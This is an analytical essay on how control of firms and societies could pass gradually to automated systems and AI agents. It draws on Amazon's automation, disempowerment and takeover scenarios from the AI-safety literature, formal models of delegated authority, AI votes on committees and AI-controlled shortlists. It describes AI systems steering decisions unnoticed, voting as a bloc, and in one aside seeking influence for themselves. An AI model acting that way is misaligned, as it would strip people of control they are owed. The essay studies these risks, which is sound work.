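# How control can pass to automated systems without the organisations involved noticing

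## The argument that control can pass without a visible moment

People might lose control of an organisation by handing its decisions to software a few at a time, each for a sound commercial reason. Eventually they would decide little of what the organisation does, and nobody could say when that happened. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have developed versions of this hypothesis since 2019, mostly for whole economies and societies, but a single company is an easier place to start.

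A hypothetical retailer of household goods first buys software to set prices. The software revises them every hour instead of once a week, as the pricing team did, and margins go up. Two years later the company automates purchasing, because its buyers cannot keep up with demand that now shifts with the hourly prices. Finally, it automates most of hiring. Software interviews and ranks applicants, and busy managers appoint whoever is at the top. Nobody ever proposes that the managers stop running the company. They can still overrule a price, cancel an order or turn an applicant down, but they do so less each year, partly because their corrections often turn out worse than what the software proposed. If the managers have stopped running the company, there is no particular day on which they stopped.

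Real firms have taken steps like these, with results that would persuade most boards. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a finding that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose 28% once both had adopted pricing software, while stations without a local rival did not change their prices. Walmart used a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts for equipment it uses. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, the chatbot closed deals in days rather than weeks, and Pactum put the average saving at 3%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that the shipping company Maersk saved 7% to 8% with automated negotiations that cover $1 billion of its yearly spending.

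The evidence on hiring is the most careful of the three. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Those who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and the people hired were no less productive. They were also 17% more likely to be at work after 30 days, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. Most of the recruiters surveyed had expected the AI interviews to be worse. The trial gives managers a good reason to automate interviews, but it provides no evidence about automating hiring decisions, because human recruiters still made all of them.

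An *automated system* is software that makes or shapes decisions. It can be a fixed rule ("match the cheapest rival, but never sell below cost") or an *AI agent*, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. An agent that keeps shops stocked might check inventory, ask suppliers for quotes, compare them and place the order. Many commercial products leave the final action to a person. Distribution Strategy Group's *Amazon Expands AI Supply Chain Push with Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes software from Amazon's cloud business that monitors operations, analyses disruptions and recommends actions. Software that only recommends still shapes decisions, and it may largely determine them if people accept nearly every recommendation.

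In a *commercial feedback loop*, automating a decision improves results, and the better results pay for and justify more automation. This can happen without anyone intending it. The retailer's extra margin from pricing software helps to buy the purchasing software, and its success makes the next proposal easier to defend.

### What happened to Amazon's buyers

Amazon has gone through something close to the retailer's first two steps. Alex Kantrowitz describes the change in *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, a book excerpt in TheWrap. Vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's goods each warehouse should hold, when the goods should arrive and what Amazon would pay. In 2012 senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this. A machine-learning team simulated the previous year's orders and compared the results with the actual numbers. When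 the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them to the vendor managers as advice. In 2015 Amazon named the programme "Hands off the Wheel", and senior managers set targets for the share of retail staff's actions that the system should handle entirely by itself.

Amazon's managers could easily override its software at first, according to former and current employees interviewed by Bloomberg for *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2018). A manager who knew of a coming advertising campaign could order more stock. Later, managers had to justify overriding the software and grew reluctant to do it. By about 2016, brands that wanted a place in one of Amazon's short sales logged in to a portal that accepted or refused the offer, instead of calling a vendor manager. Meanwhile, Amazon's marketplace, where outside merchants sell without dealing with any employee,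 earned an operating margin of 10%, compared with 5% for the staffed retail business, according to one person familiar with the finances. Amazon eventually began to merge the marketplace and retail teams.

No single change ended the vendor managers' authority, and each was supported by figures. But people did notice. At a meeting about the programme's targets, one employee said that staff were clearly working themselves out of a job. The room laughed, and the presenter more or less agreed. Amazon's leaders had also deliberately set out to automate these tasks, to free staff to build new products, according to the company's website. The leaders may have gained control over purchasing, because they no longer had to work through buyers with their own habits and favourite suppliers. The case therefore shows how a group of employees can lose control in small steps, but not that a company's leaders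 can lose it in the same way, or that anyone can lose it without noticing.

### Three statements of the argument

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gave an early and influential version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Large-scale trial and error is a good way to persuade a voter to choose a candidate, but a poor way to help the voter work out whether that candidate deserves the vote. Machine learning widens this gap because it makes trial and error much more powerful. Companies therefore get better at raising profit, which stands in for value to customers, and police forces get better at reducing the number of complaints, which stands in for safety. For a while, people notice when a measure no longer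 reflects its purpose, and they fix the measure. As the system grows more complex, the fixes become too difficult for human reasoning and are also left to trial and error. Christiano concludes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong.

That sentence concerns consensus, and Christiano does not say that nobody will see anything. On the contrary, he expects many people to have a vague sense that something is wrong, and he expects populist pushes for reform and states that try to put on the brakes. Informed people will still disagree, because most people really will be getting richer for a time, and because the process will resemble familiar troubles such as corporate lobbying. Someone could see the shift quite clearly in this scenario and be unable to prove it to a colleague. (The second half of the essay is a different story, about AI systems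 that seek influence for themselves, and it mostly ends in sudden breakdown.)

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, set his version inside companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, "management assistant" software reads a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them, and firms that do without it fall behind. The most automated firms trade faster with one another than with other firms, and in time they form a "production web" that needs no input from outside. Within a few years software and robots have replaced almost all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Each firm seems to maximise production, but its real objectives lie in a large set of numerical parameters that nobody can read, left over from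 when developers tuned the software for good business results. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts cannot help, because antitrust law depends on harm to consumers, who are enjoying cheap goods.

Critch retells the production web story with the engineers automated before the managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same. His main point is that competitive pressure drives the process, whoever takes each step and in whatever order. People in the story do eventually realise "with collective certainty" what has happened, but by then the companies are too well defended, and too entangled with basic needs, for anyone to stop them.

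*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument, whereas Critch tells a story. It argues that the economy, culture and states serve people tolerably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour and thought, so they would stop working if they neglected people too badly. AI that replaces this labour and thought weakens both people's ability to steer the systems and the systems' dependence on people. It may also pursue more effectively whatever the systems already reward, including things that are bad for people. Problems in one system then spread to the others, as when companies spend their profits on shaping policy. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment, and it ends with people no longer able to command resources or influence outcomes.

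They consider the objection that humans would notice what is happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "Not necessarily." Their reason, that pressure on one system spreads to the next, explains why people might fail to stop the process but not why they might fail to notice it. Their support for a failure to notice is weaker. They suggest that rapid growth could mask the loss of influence, and they point out that many of the systems in question offer no outside reference point against which to measure it. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is an observed case of people failing to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the concern to armed forces, where subtle decreases in human control might go undetected until people had already ceded authority, and proposes research on methods that could reveal the trend earlier.

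*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes a closely related idea, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many small harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Unlike the transfer of control described here, that collapse would presumably be very visible.

The main recent objection comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, uses only feedback that reinforces the risk and leaves out feedback that would slow it. A slide into disempowerment without serious conflict seems unlikely to him, because societies reflect on what is happening to them, and people form movements, fight over new technologies and sometimes reverse a trend. His complaint about emphasis is fair, but it overstates how passive the people in these scenarios are.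 Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance through the state and through culture, and argue that it may backfire, for example because a government that pays its citizens out of AI profits gains leverage over them. Whether opposition would usually fail in this way is an unsettled empirical question. Jedlička's mechanisms probably have less force inside a single firm, where an employee who objects can lose the job, than in a democracy.

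### The premises

Applied to an organisation and its participants (the people who work in, manage, direct or own it), the argument has four premises.

1. Control comes in degrees and is spread over many decisions.
2. Each step has a good justification for whoever takes it.
3. What participants watch does not register control.
4. Reversal grows harder as the shift proceeds.

*Conclusion:* participants may lose control of an organisation with no moment at which they could have seen it go.

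The first premise, that control comes in degrees, is the least controversial. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says it is not a "binary state". A person can lose control at one level and keep it at another, and one group can lose it while another does not. Amazon's vendor managers and senior leaders fit that description well. On this view, the retailer's managers can also keep the recognised right to decide long after they have stopped making many of the decisions.

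The second premise rests on results like those from Walmart and the hiring trial, and on competitive pressure. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates this pressure with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. Its owner has known the workers' families for years but replaces the workers because a rival has cheaper robots. The premise does not require the steps to be good for anyone else, and drivers who filled up at those German petrol stations had no reason to welcome the software.

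The third premise is the weakest as it stands. The retailer's managers watch margins, empty shelves and the time it takes to fill a vacancy, and all of these can improve while the managers lose control. But Amazon's senior managers tracked the share of actions that the system handled by itself, a very direct measure of delegation, and treated a rise in it as success. Some companies also describe the danger in their own documents. *Unmitigated?* (2026) collects examples, including IBM's warning that AI agents could affect people's ability to make choices and act independently, and Salesforce's warning that its AI might send emails no sales manager had reviewed. The premise would be easier to believe if it were that the figures people watch either leave control out or count its transfer as progress. This change would also make the conclusion less secure, because people who already see a measure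 of delegation could come to interpret it differently.

Amazon's experience gives some support to the fourth premise. TheWrap reports that many vendor managers moved to other roles as the software took over. The company would therefore have to rebuild their skill before it could take the work back. An error in the same programme's forecasting system suggests why that skill matters. The system got white socks wrong, and Ralf Herbrich, who led the machine-learning team, was incredulous because they ought to be easy to forecast. He ordered a review, which found 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings. The correction began because Herbrich had his own idea of what the forecast should look like, and a company with fewer such people would presumably catch fewer errors of this kind. This evidence suggests that taking back control gets harder, but it does not establish a point after which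 people could no longer feasibly do so.

The premises support three claims that are easy to confuse: the shift has no sharp boundary, participants do not notice it, and they cannot undo it. Any one can be true without the others. For example, the vendor managers' authority faded gradually, but they saw it happening. A board could also vote on a known date to hand over a whole class of decisions and not understand what it had done.

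The argument does not depend on a hostile AI, a plan to remove people from control, or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If the software at two petrol stations learns to stop undercutting the other's prices, drivers pay more and competition has ended, though neither owner decided to end it and the software is not hostile to anyone. Amazon's leaders planned to automate purchasing, which is different from planning to remove people from control, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and institutions following their local incentives is enough for control to pass. Many small improvements in AI would also be enough, if each was just good enough to justify the next delegation. A sudden jump might speed up the process, but it would also make it easier to identify when control passed.

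## What it means to control a decision

A manager at the hypothetical retailer approves an order for 400 kettles proposed on her purchasing screen. Whether she controlled that purchase depends on what would have happened if she had wanted 200, which the approval does not record. If she would have noticed that the order was too large and cut it, she controlled the purchase, even though she changed nothing. But if she approves every order because she has ninety more to get through before lunch, she did not control it, since the retailer would have bought 400 kettles whatever she wanted.

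A person controls a decision to the extent that the outcome would have been different had she wanted something different. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), the political theorist Brian Barry defined power similarly, as a person's ability to change outcomes, in the direction she wants, from what they would otherwise have been. He used "luck" to mean how far the outcome would have suited her without her intervention. A manager who wants 400 kettles, and gets them through software she never checks, is lucky in Barry's sense. Her luck can last for years without giving her any reason to complain.

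The test concerns outcomes, so it is narrower than some other ideas of power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over other people (the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not) from a person's power to do things, such as build a good life. The manager can lose control of the kettle orders even if nobody gains power over her and her life outside work gets no worse.

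The owners of an organisation may also have little control over its decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, point out that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that the executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose. Legal responsibility can also differ from control. Aghion and Tirole describe a common legal view that a superior who had the right to intervene should answer for harm that a subordinate caused and cannot pay for, which can make her liable for a decision she knew nothing about. They add that legal specialists increasingly wanted liability to also reflect real control, so that directors who oversee only a few activities would be more liable than directors who oversee many.

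A person can take part in a decision without being able to change it. If a five-member committee decides by majority and votes unanimously for a new warehouse, no single member could have stopped it by voting the other way. The members still controlled the decision together, because any three of them could have blocked it. The test for control therefore has to cover groups as well as individuals.

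### An owner and her software

Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which of several projects is best for themselves. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers, even if the subordinate disagrees. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal, because choosing without that knowledge could turn out much worse for her. He then has real authority over the choice of project, although she still has the formal authority to reject his proposal.

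Software can take the subordinate's place. Suppose the retailer's owner finds her best option with probability E, at a cost to her of E²/2 in time and effort. The software finds its own best option with probability e. Her best option is worth 1 to her, and the software's is worth α on average, where α is at most 1. If neither has an answer, nothing happens and she gets nothing. Her expected payoff is

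E + (1 − E)eα − E²/2.

Investigating a little more gains the owner 1 − αe, since she could expect αe from the software anyway, but the extra effort lowers her payoff by E. She therefore stops at E = 1 − αe, so she investigates less as the software improves. The software really decides when it has an answer and she does not, which happens in (1 − E)e, or αe², of cases. Her payoff is (1 + α²e²)/2, which rises as e rises. With α = 0.9, the results are as follows.

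| Software finds its best option (e) | Owner decides | Software decides | Nobody has an answer | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.667 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.68 |
| 0.745 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 72.9% | 8.1% | 0.83 |

As e goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the software's share of decisions more than triples, and the owner is better off at every point along the way. The share passes one half near e = 0.745, but nothing visible happens there. The owner's effort and payoff change about as fast as they did just before, and she can still cancel any order. Someone could date the transfer of control to that point or to e = 0.667, where the software begins to settle more cases than the owner does, and no fact about the company would show which choice was correct.

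The owner's interventions would also do little to reveal that control had shifted. Suppose α is the chance that she and the software have the same favourite, and that the software's favourite is worth nothing to her when they differ. She then overrules 5.5% of its recommendations when e is 0.5 and 1.9% when e is 0.9. Aghion and Tirole mention counting overrulings as one way to measure real authority, corrected for subordinates who never propose what they expect the boss to reject. Here the count starts low and falls as e rises, and the owner could reasonably, and correctly, conclude that the software has improved.

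Real authority can shift even if the software never improves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with more subordinates has less attention for each. Suppose the owner opens a second shop with the same software (e = 0.5), and her cost depends on her total effort across both shops. She finds the best option in 27.5% of decisions at each shop instead of 55%, and the software's share rises from 22.5% to about 36%. Her total payoff rises from 0.60 to 1.05, so she would presumably open the shop. Urgency has a similar effect, because a superior with less time to investigate is more likely to approve proposals without checking them. Changing prices every hour instead of every week might by itself transfer a good deal of real authority to the software.

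This version holds e fixed, because the software's accuracy does not depend on how much its supervisor investigates. In Aghion and Tirole's original model, the subordinate makes less effort when his boss investigates more, because he expects her to overrule him. This gives her a reason to investigate less, and Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when it overloads its managers somewhat, since an overloaded manager cannot interfere much.

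A firm that still relies on its employees' knowledge also has to consider their effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a principal who can give authority to a person or an AI. When she needs the person to work to learn about the options, she is more likely to give that person authority and to invest less in making the AI reliable. The danger, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2020), is that people who rely on the AI "fall asleep at the wheel". A real owner might therefore stop delegating well before the bottom row of the table.

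### When delegation is a loss of control

The owner gets more of what she wants as the software takes over, and whether she also loses control depends on why α is high. The software might be good at working out what she wants and acting on it. If she decided tomorrow to favour local suppliers, its orders would change, and she would pass the counterfactual test even in cases she never looked at. Alternatively, the software might pursue profit margins, which happen to be what she cares about today. The same change of mind would then affect only the cases she investigated herself, which are 19% of the total when e is 0.9, until she started to check more. In the other cases she had been lucky, in Barry's sense. Her payoff is the same in both situations until she changes her mind, so the two situations are identical in the model.

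People disagree about whether they should want to keep control at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to aligned AI. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about Kulveit and colleagues' paper doubts that their scenario is plausible if developers can align each AI system with their intentions at little extra cost. Both points are persuasive when an owner's software follows her wishes, because she has then delegated her decisions much as she might to a loyal and very capable deputy.

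The owner has less chance to check the software's loyalty as the software improves. When e is 0.5, she and the software both have an answer in 27.5% of cases, so she can compare the two. When e is 0.9, this falls to 17%. If the software's choices were worth 0.4 to her but she kept assuming they were worth 0.9, her payoff would be 0.46, less than the 0.50 she could get without software. An owner who kept good accounts would probably notice if the missing value were money, but she might miss the loss of something the accounts leave out, such as her suppliers' trust.

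The owner's calculation also leaves out the effect on other people. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People add to the shared knowledge when they make an effort to learn, and accurate AI agents give them less reason to do so. The Stone Center's research summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), reports that in this model modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but the harm outweighs the benefit when agentic AI is very accurate, and there can be a tipping point. An owner who cuts her own investigation from 55% of cases to 19% may be making a sensible choice that would be harmful if every owner made it. This result is theoretical, and it is unclear how strong the effect would be in practice.

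### Seats on a committee

Groups make many important decisions, and Aghion and Tirole's model is little help in analysing how a vote changes when some of the voters are AI systems. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study this problem using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Their basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

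They also identify three pathways by which people can lose influence:

- *Human disenfranchisement*: fewer people hold decision-making roles. (Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for something much bigger, humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.)
- *AI enfranchisement*: AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who makes up the decisive groups.
- *AI agenda control*: AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

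In a hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace the people one seat at a time, each replacement disenfranchises a person and enfranchises an AI system.

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
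| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI systems hold two of the five seats, the three people can still settle anything if they agree. When AI systems hold three, the two people can settle nothing without an AI vote, and the AI members can settle everything without a human one. This change is abrupt, and anyone with access to the minutes could date it. It contradicts the first premise of the argument, that control comes in degrees, if that premise is meant to cover every kind of decision. The change would show in which members make up the minimal coalitions, but not in the size of those coalitions, which stays at three throughout.

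Under a different voting rule, the people can lose the ability to act alone before the AI members gain it. If the committee needs four votes out of five, the people lose this ability when the second AI member joins, but the AI members don't gain it until the fourth joins. While there are two or three AI members, each side can block the other.

The step from two AI seats to three also matters less if the AI members disagree among themselves. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures a voter's power as the share of all possible voting orders in which that voter casts the deciding vote. If all five members vote independently, each has 20% of the power, whether human or AI, and the third AI seat adds no more than the second did. If the AI members always vote together, as copies of the same software might, they have 20% of the power with one seat,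 50% with two and 100% with three. By this measure, a company that gave the same software two of the five votes would give up half the power before the software had a majority.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) argues that shareholder voting would be a good real-world test of AI-enabled representation. Mutual fund investors already typically leave their votes to asset managers, so AI representatives could gain votes a few investors at a time and might eventually cast a majority. Whether that majority mattered for control would depend on the counterfactual test. If an investor's representative would have voted differently had she wanted it to, she might have more control than she has through an asset manager today.

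Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state for this erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A related theorem by Maniquet and Mongin, restated in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026), shows how a group that sorts items into categories can end up with only one decider. Roughly, the theorem assumes that the group classifies each item using only its members' opinions about that item, and that a unanimous opinion prevails. The decisive coalitions then form an ultrafilter, which means in part that the overlap between any two of them is also decisive. In a finite group, one can keep taking overlaps until a single member is left, who decides everything. This does not happen in a five-member committee that decides by majority, because two groups of three may share only one member, who cannot decide alone.

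A single minimal coalition does not by itself mean that AI is in charge, since a sole owner who makes every decision also forms one. AI can also be in charge when there are many minimal coalitions. A committee of five AI members under majority rule has ten, and none of them includes a person. Anyone using the end state as a warning would therefore also have to check who is in the coalition.

Whether people could get out of the end state is a separate question. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might not: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. These are plausible empirical claims, but they do not follow from the mathematics of coalitions. If shareholders could dismiss an all-AI committee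 next week and had people ready to replace it, the committee's control would be complete but easy to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this distinction. It rates people's influence at a given time from 0 to 1, but counts disempowerment as permanent only if they also have no realistic means of restoring that influence.

### Shortlists

Software can also control a committee without having a seat on it. Suppose five people must choose one of a hundred possible sites for a warehouse, and software gives them a shortlist of three. All ten minimal coalitions still consist entirely of people. Suppose also that the members would all rank the hundred sites in the same order, and that they always choose the highest-ranked site on the shortlist. Software built to favour a particular site can get it chosen by listing it with two sites the members like less. This works for every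 site except the members' two least favourite, so the software can bring about 98 of the 100 possible outcomes even if every member votes honestly.

A shortlist can also be harmless. If the software reliably lists the three sites the members would have ranked highest, they save a lot of reading and lose nothing. If its criteria are unrelated to theirs, the three sites are effectively random, and the members' favourite has a 3% chance of making the list.

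Under the counterfactual test, the members controlled the choice among the three shortlisted sites, but they could have chosen one of the other 97 only if they were able to see the full list and bring sites back. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people do not know about the options the AI left out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to the same problem and concludes that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. The retailer's managers, who appoint whichever applicant the software ranks first, are an extreme case.

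Agenda control is much older than software. A committee secretary who drew up the shortlist had the same power, and members who trusted the secretary may have known just as little about the options left off it. Software may make the problem larger, because one product can prepare shortlists for thousands of committees and leave out the same kinds of option every time.

Agenda control has no threshold like the third AI seat. If the shortlist contains fifty sites, the software can bring about 51 of the hundred outcomes. That number rises to 91 with ten sites and 98 with three, and each site removed from the list adds exactly one outcome. The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form, because control over which options people see can pass gradually even though votes have thresholds. This still covers much of what companies do, since they often automate by letting software recommend, as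 Amazon did when it first showed forecasts to its vendor managers.

### Whether anyone controlled the whole before

The economist Friedrich Hayek's account of markets suggests the objection that nobody controlled their total result before AI, so nobody can lose control of it now. Hayek argued that prices coordinate knowledge scattered among huge numbers of people, each of whom has only a small part of it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, most of them without knowing or caring why. Even before AI, a whole system could also go somewhere its members did not want. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* gives the example of nations locked in an endless arms race and counts it as a kind of disempowerment.

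Hayek's account is a good reason to doubt that any individual controlled the economy. If one customer had wanted a different kettle, shops would still have stocked the same ones. But if most customers had wanted something else, manufacturers that kept making the old kettles would have gone out of business. People therefore passed the counterfactual test as a group, though hardly any of them passed it alone.

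People could influence production without understanding the economy because companies needed them as workers and buyers. Workers could strike, and customers could go elsewhere. The sociologist Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* treats power and dependence as parts of a single reciprocal relation, and Kulveit and colleagues' point about dependence on human labour supplies a similar reply to Hayek. If companies could produce without workers and sell mainly to one another, as in Critch's production web, production might continue unchanged even if everyone wanted something different.

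The reply works, but it describes a loss of bargaining power, which is less than the power to steer the economy. The loss also may not affect everyone. The owners of automated companies would still have profits to spend, so production could keep responding to buyers, though to fewer and richer ones. This assumes that owners can make their companies pay out the profits, which requires ownership to still carry some real authority.

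Hayek's point is weaker inside a company, where particular people do have the right to decide. Even so, the head of a large retailer never chose most of the kettles it sold. Aghion and Tirole similarly note that presidents actually control only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Comparing today's company with one whose head decided everything would therefore exaggerate the effect of automation. Buyers, store managers and clerks made most of the decisions that the head did not, and they could argue with her, explain themselves or refuse. If software replaces them and follows her instructions, she may have more control than before, while the people in the company collectively have less.

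## What "no detectable transition point" can mean

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 kinds of recurring decision, such as whether to refund a customer, how much stock to hold and whom to promote. People make all of them at first, and then the firm automates one kind a week. For simplicity, assume that people fully control each kind of decision until the firm automates it and have no control afterwards, because nobody checks the software and it would not change its decisions if people wanted something different. After 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, people control none of these decisions.

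A *transition point* is a moment when people stop controlling a set of decisions. Saying that this firm had no detectable transition point could mean four things.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| There is no sharp boundary between the weeks when people control the firm and the weeks when they do not | A single step that took the firm from one condition to the other |
| There is a sharp boundary, but noise hides it | Better data that show only a gradual change, or existing data that already show the boundary plainly |
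| The evidence is available, but nobody attends to it | People who did look and drew the right conclusion, or proof that the firm never had the evidence |
| Individuals notice, but it never becomes common knowledge | An event after which everyone knew, and knew that the others knew |

The first two claims contradict each other, and the remedies differ too. More data would help if noise hid a boundary, but not if the firm already had the figures and nobody read them.

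The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* makes a distinction similar to the one between a hidden boundary and a missing one. A *relative* borderline case is unclear only by a particular method of finding out. For example, detectives sometimes could not tell which identical twin had committed a murder until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. An *absolute* borderline case would stay unclear whatever anyone measured. If one of the firm's systems stopped following head office's instructions in week 420, and ordinary variation in its orders hid this for months, the date would be unclear only in the relative sense. People can also decide too early that a question has no answer. Anatomists can find where a snake's tail begins by following the body down from the rib cage, although the question may sound unanswerable.

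### What Christiano's sentence supports

Christiano's remark that there may never be a discrete point at which consensus forms about the failure supports only the claim about common knowledge. It could be true even if the change was sharp and somebody measured it on the day, or if people eventually agreed about it but too gradually for the agreement to have a date. The educated elites in *What failure looks like* are also unsure whether the state of affairs is good or bad, which is a different question from who is in control. Everyone in the 1,000-decision firm could agree that software makes 700 kinds of decision and still argue about whether anything has gone wrong.

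Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) explains how people can notice a danger and not act. It describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. If three students had each responded independently at the 75% rate, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups. Although eight groups is a small sample, that is far more than the three in eight that responded.

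In Yudkowsky's explanation, each student tried to look calm while checking the others, who were also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because it creates common knowledge, which Grace (2021) describes as everyone knowing that everyone knows, and so on. By week 600, the firm's managers could be in the students' position, each privately thinking that software runs the company while watching the others calmly approve the next step.

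People disagree about how much a signal of this kind matters. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace's reply to Yudkowsky, called the evidence that people coordinate well ahead of a risk without such a signal "remarkably slim", citing COVID-19, the Challenger disaster and Chernobyl. Those cases show that people failed to act in time, but not that a lack of common knowledge was the cause. Common knowledge may also not be enough. The Amazon staff who laughed at the remark about working themselves out of a job presumably all knew that the others knew, but the programme still went ahead.

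### The firm as a heap

The claim that there is no sharp boundary has a much older form. The Greek philosopher Eubulides usually gets the credit for the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of wheat seems never to turn it into something else, so by repeating the step one could apparently show that a single grain is a heap. The same reasoning applies to the firm:

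1. With no kinds of decision automated, people control the firm.
2. If people control the firm with *n* kinds automated, they still control it with *n* + 1.
3. Therefore, people control the firm with all 1,000 automated.

The argument also works in reverse. People do not control the firm when software makes every decision, and giving them back one of a thousand kinds of decision would not change that. Repeating this step until people make every decision again implies that they did not control the firm at the start either. That conclusion is plainly false, and so is the conclusion of the original argument.

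According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument must meet at least three conditions. It must order cases along a dimension that determines whether a word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only very slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. The example of the firm meets the third condition by construction. It meets the first two only if the 1,000 kinds of decision matter about equally, but in real firms they do not.

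Suppose for now that they do. Suppose also that nobody disputes that people control the firm while they make at least two thirds of the kinds of decision, and have lost control once they make fewer than a third. Whether people control the firm in weeks 334 to 666 is then open to dispute. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular theories about such cases: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth.

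*Epistemicism* is the view that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, holds that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap, but that we cannot know which grain it is. The second premise of the argument about the firm would then be false for exactly one value of *n*. Suppose the last week of human control was week 512. A manager who said that week that people still controlled the firm would have been right only by luck, because she would have said the same in week 513, when it was false but nothing she could see had changed. She therefore did not know in week 512 that people were still in control. She could have known it only in earlier weeks, further from the boundary.

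*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1995) argues that epistemicists must explain why anyone should believe that sharp cut-offs exist and why nobody can locate them. The manager's luck bears only on where the cut-off is. The case for its existence rests mostly on ordinary logic. If people controlled the firm in week 0 and did not in week 1,000, there must have been a first week when they did not. Williamson holds that people's use of a word fixes its boundary, but that they cannot know all the facts about that use, or the rule that leads from those facts to the boundary. Even supporters of this view grant that it seems implausible.

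The last week of human control could have been any of the 334 weeks from 333 to 666, so if all were equally likely, each would have a chance of about 0.3%. A manager at the firm who rounds each chance down to zero is committed to believing that human control never ends. Some philosophers reply that the chance is zero. Hartry Field, for example, thinks it would be irrational for someone to worry that he had become old a moment ago. If Field is right, a manager who objects to a step would need a reason other than the possibility that it is the one that ends human control.

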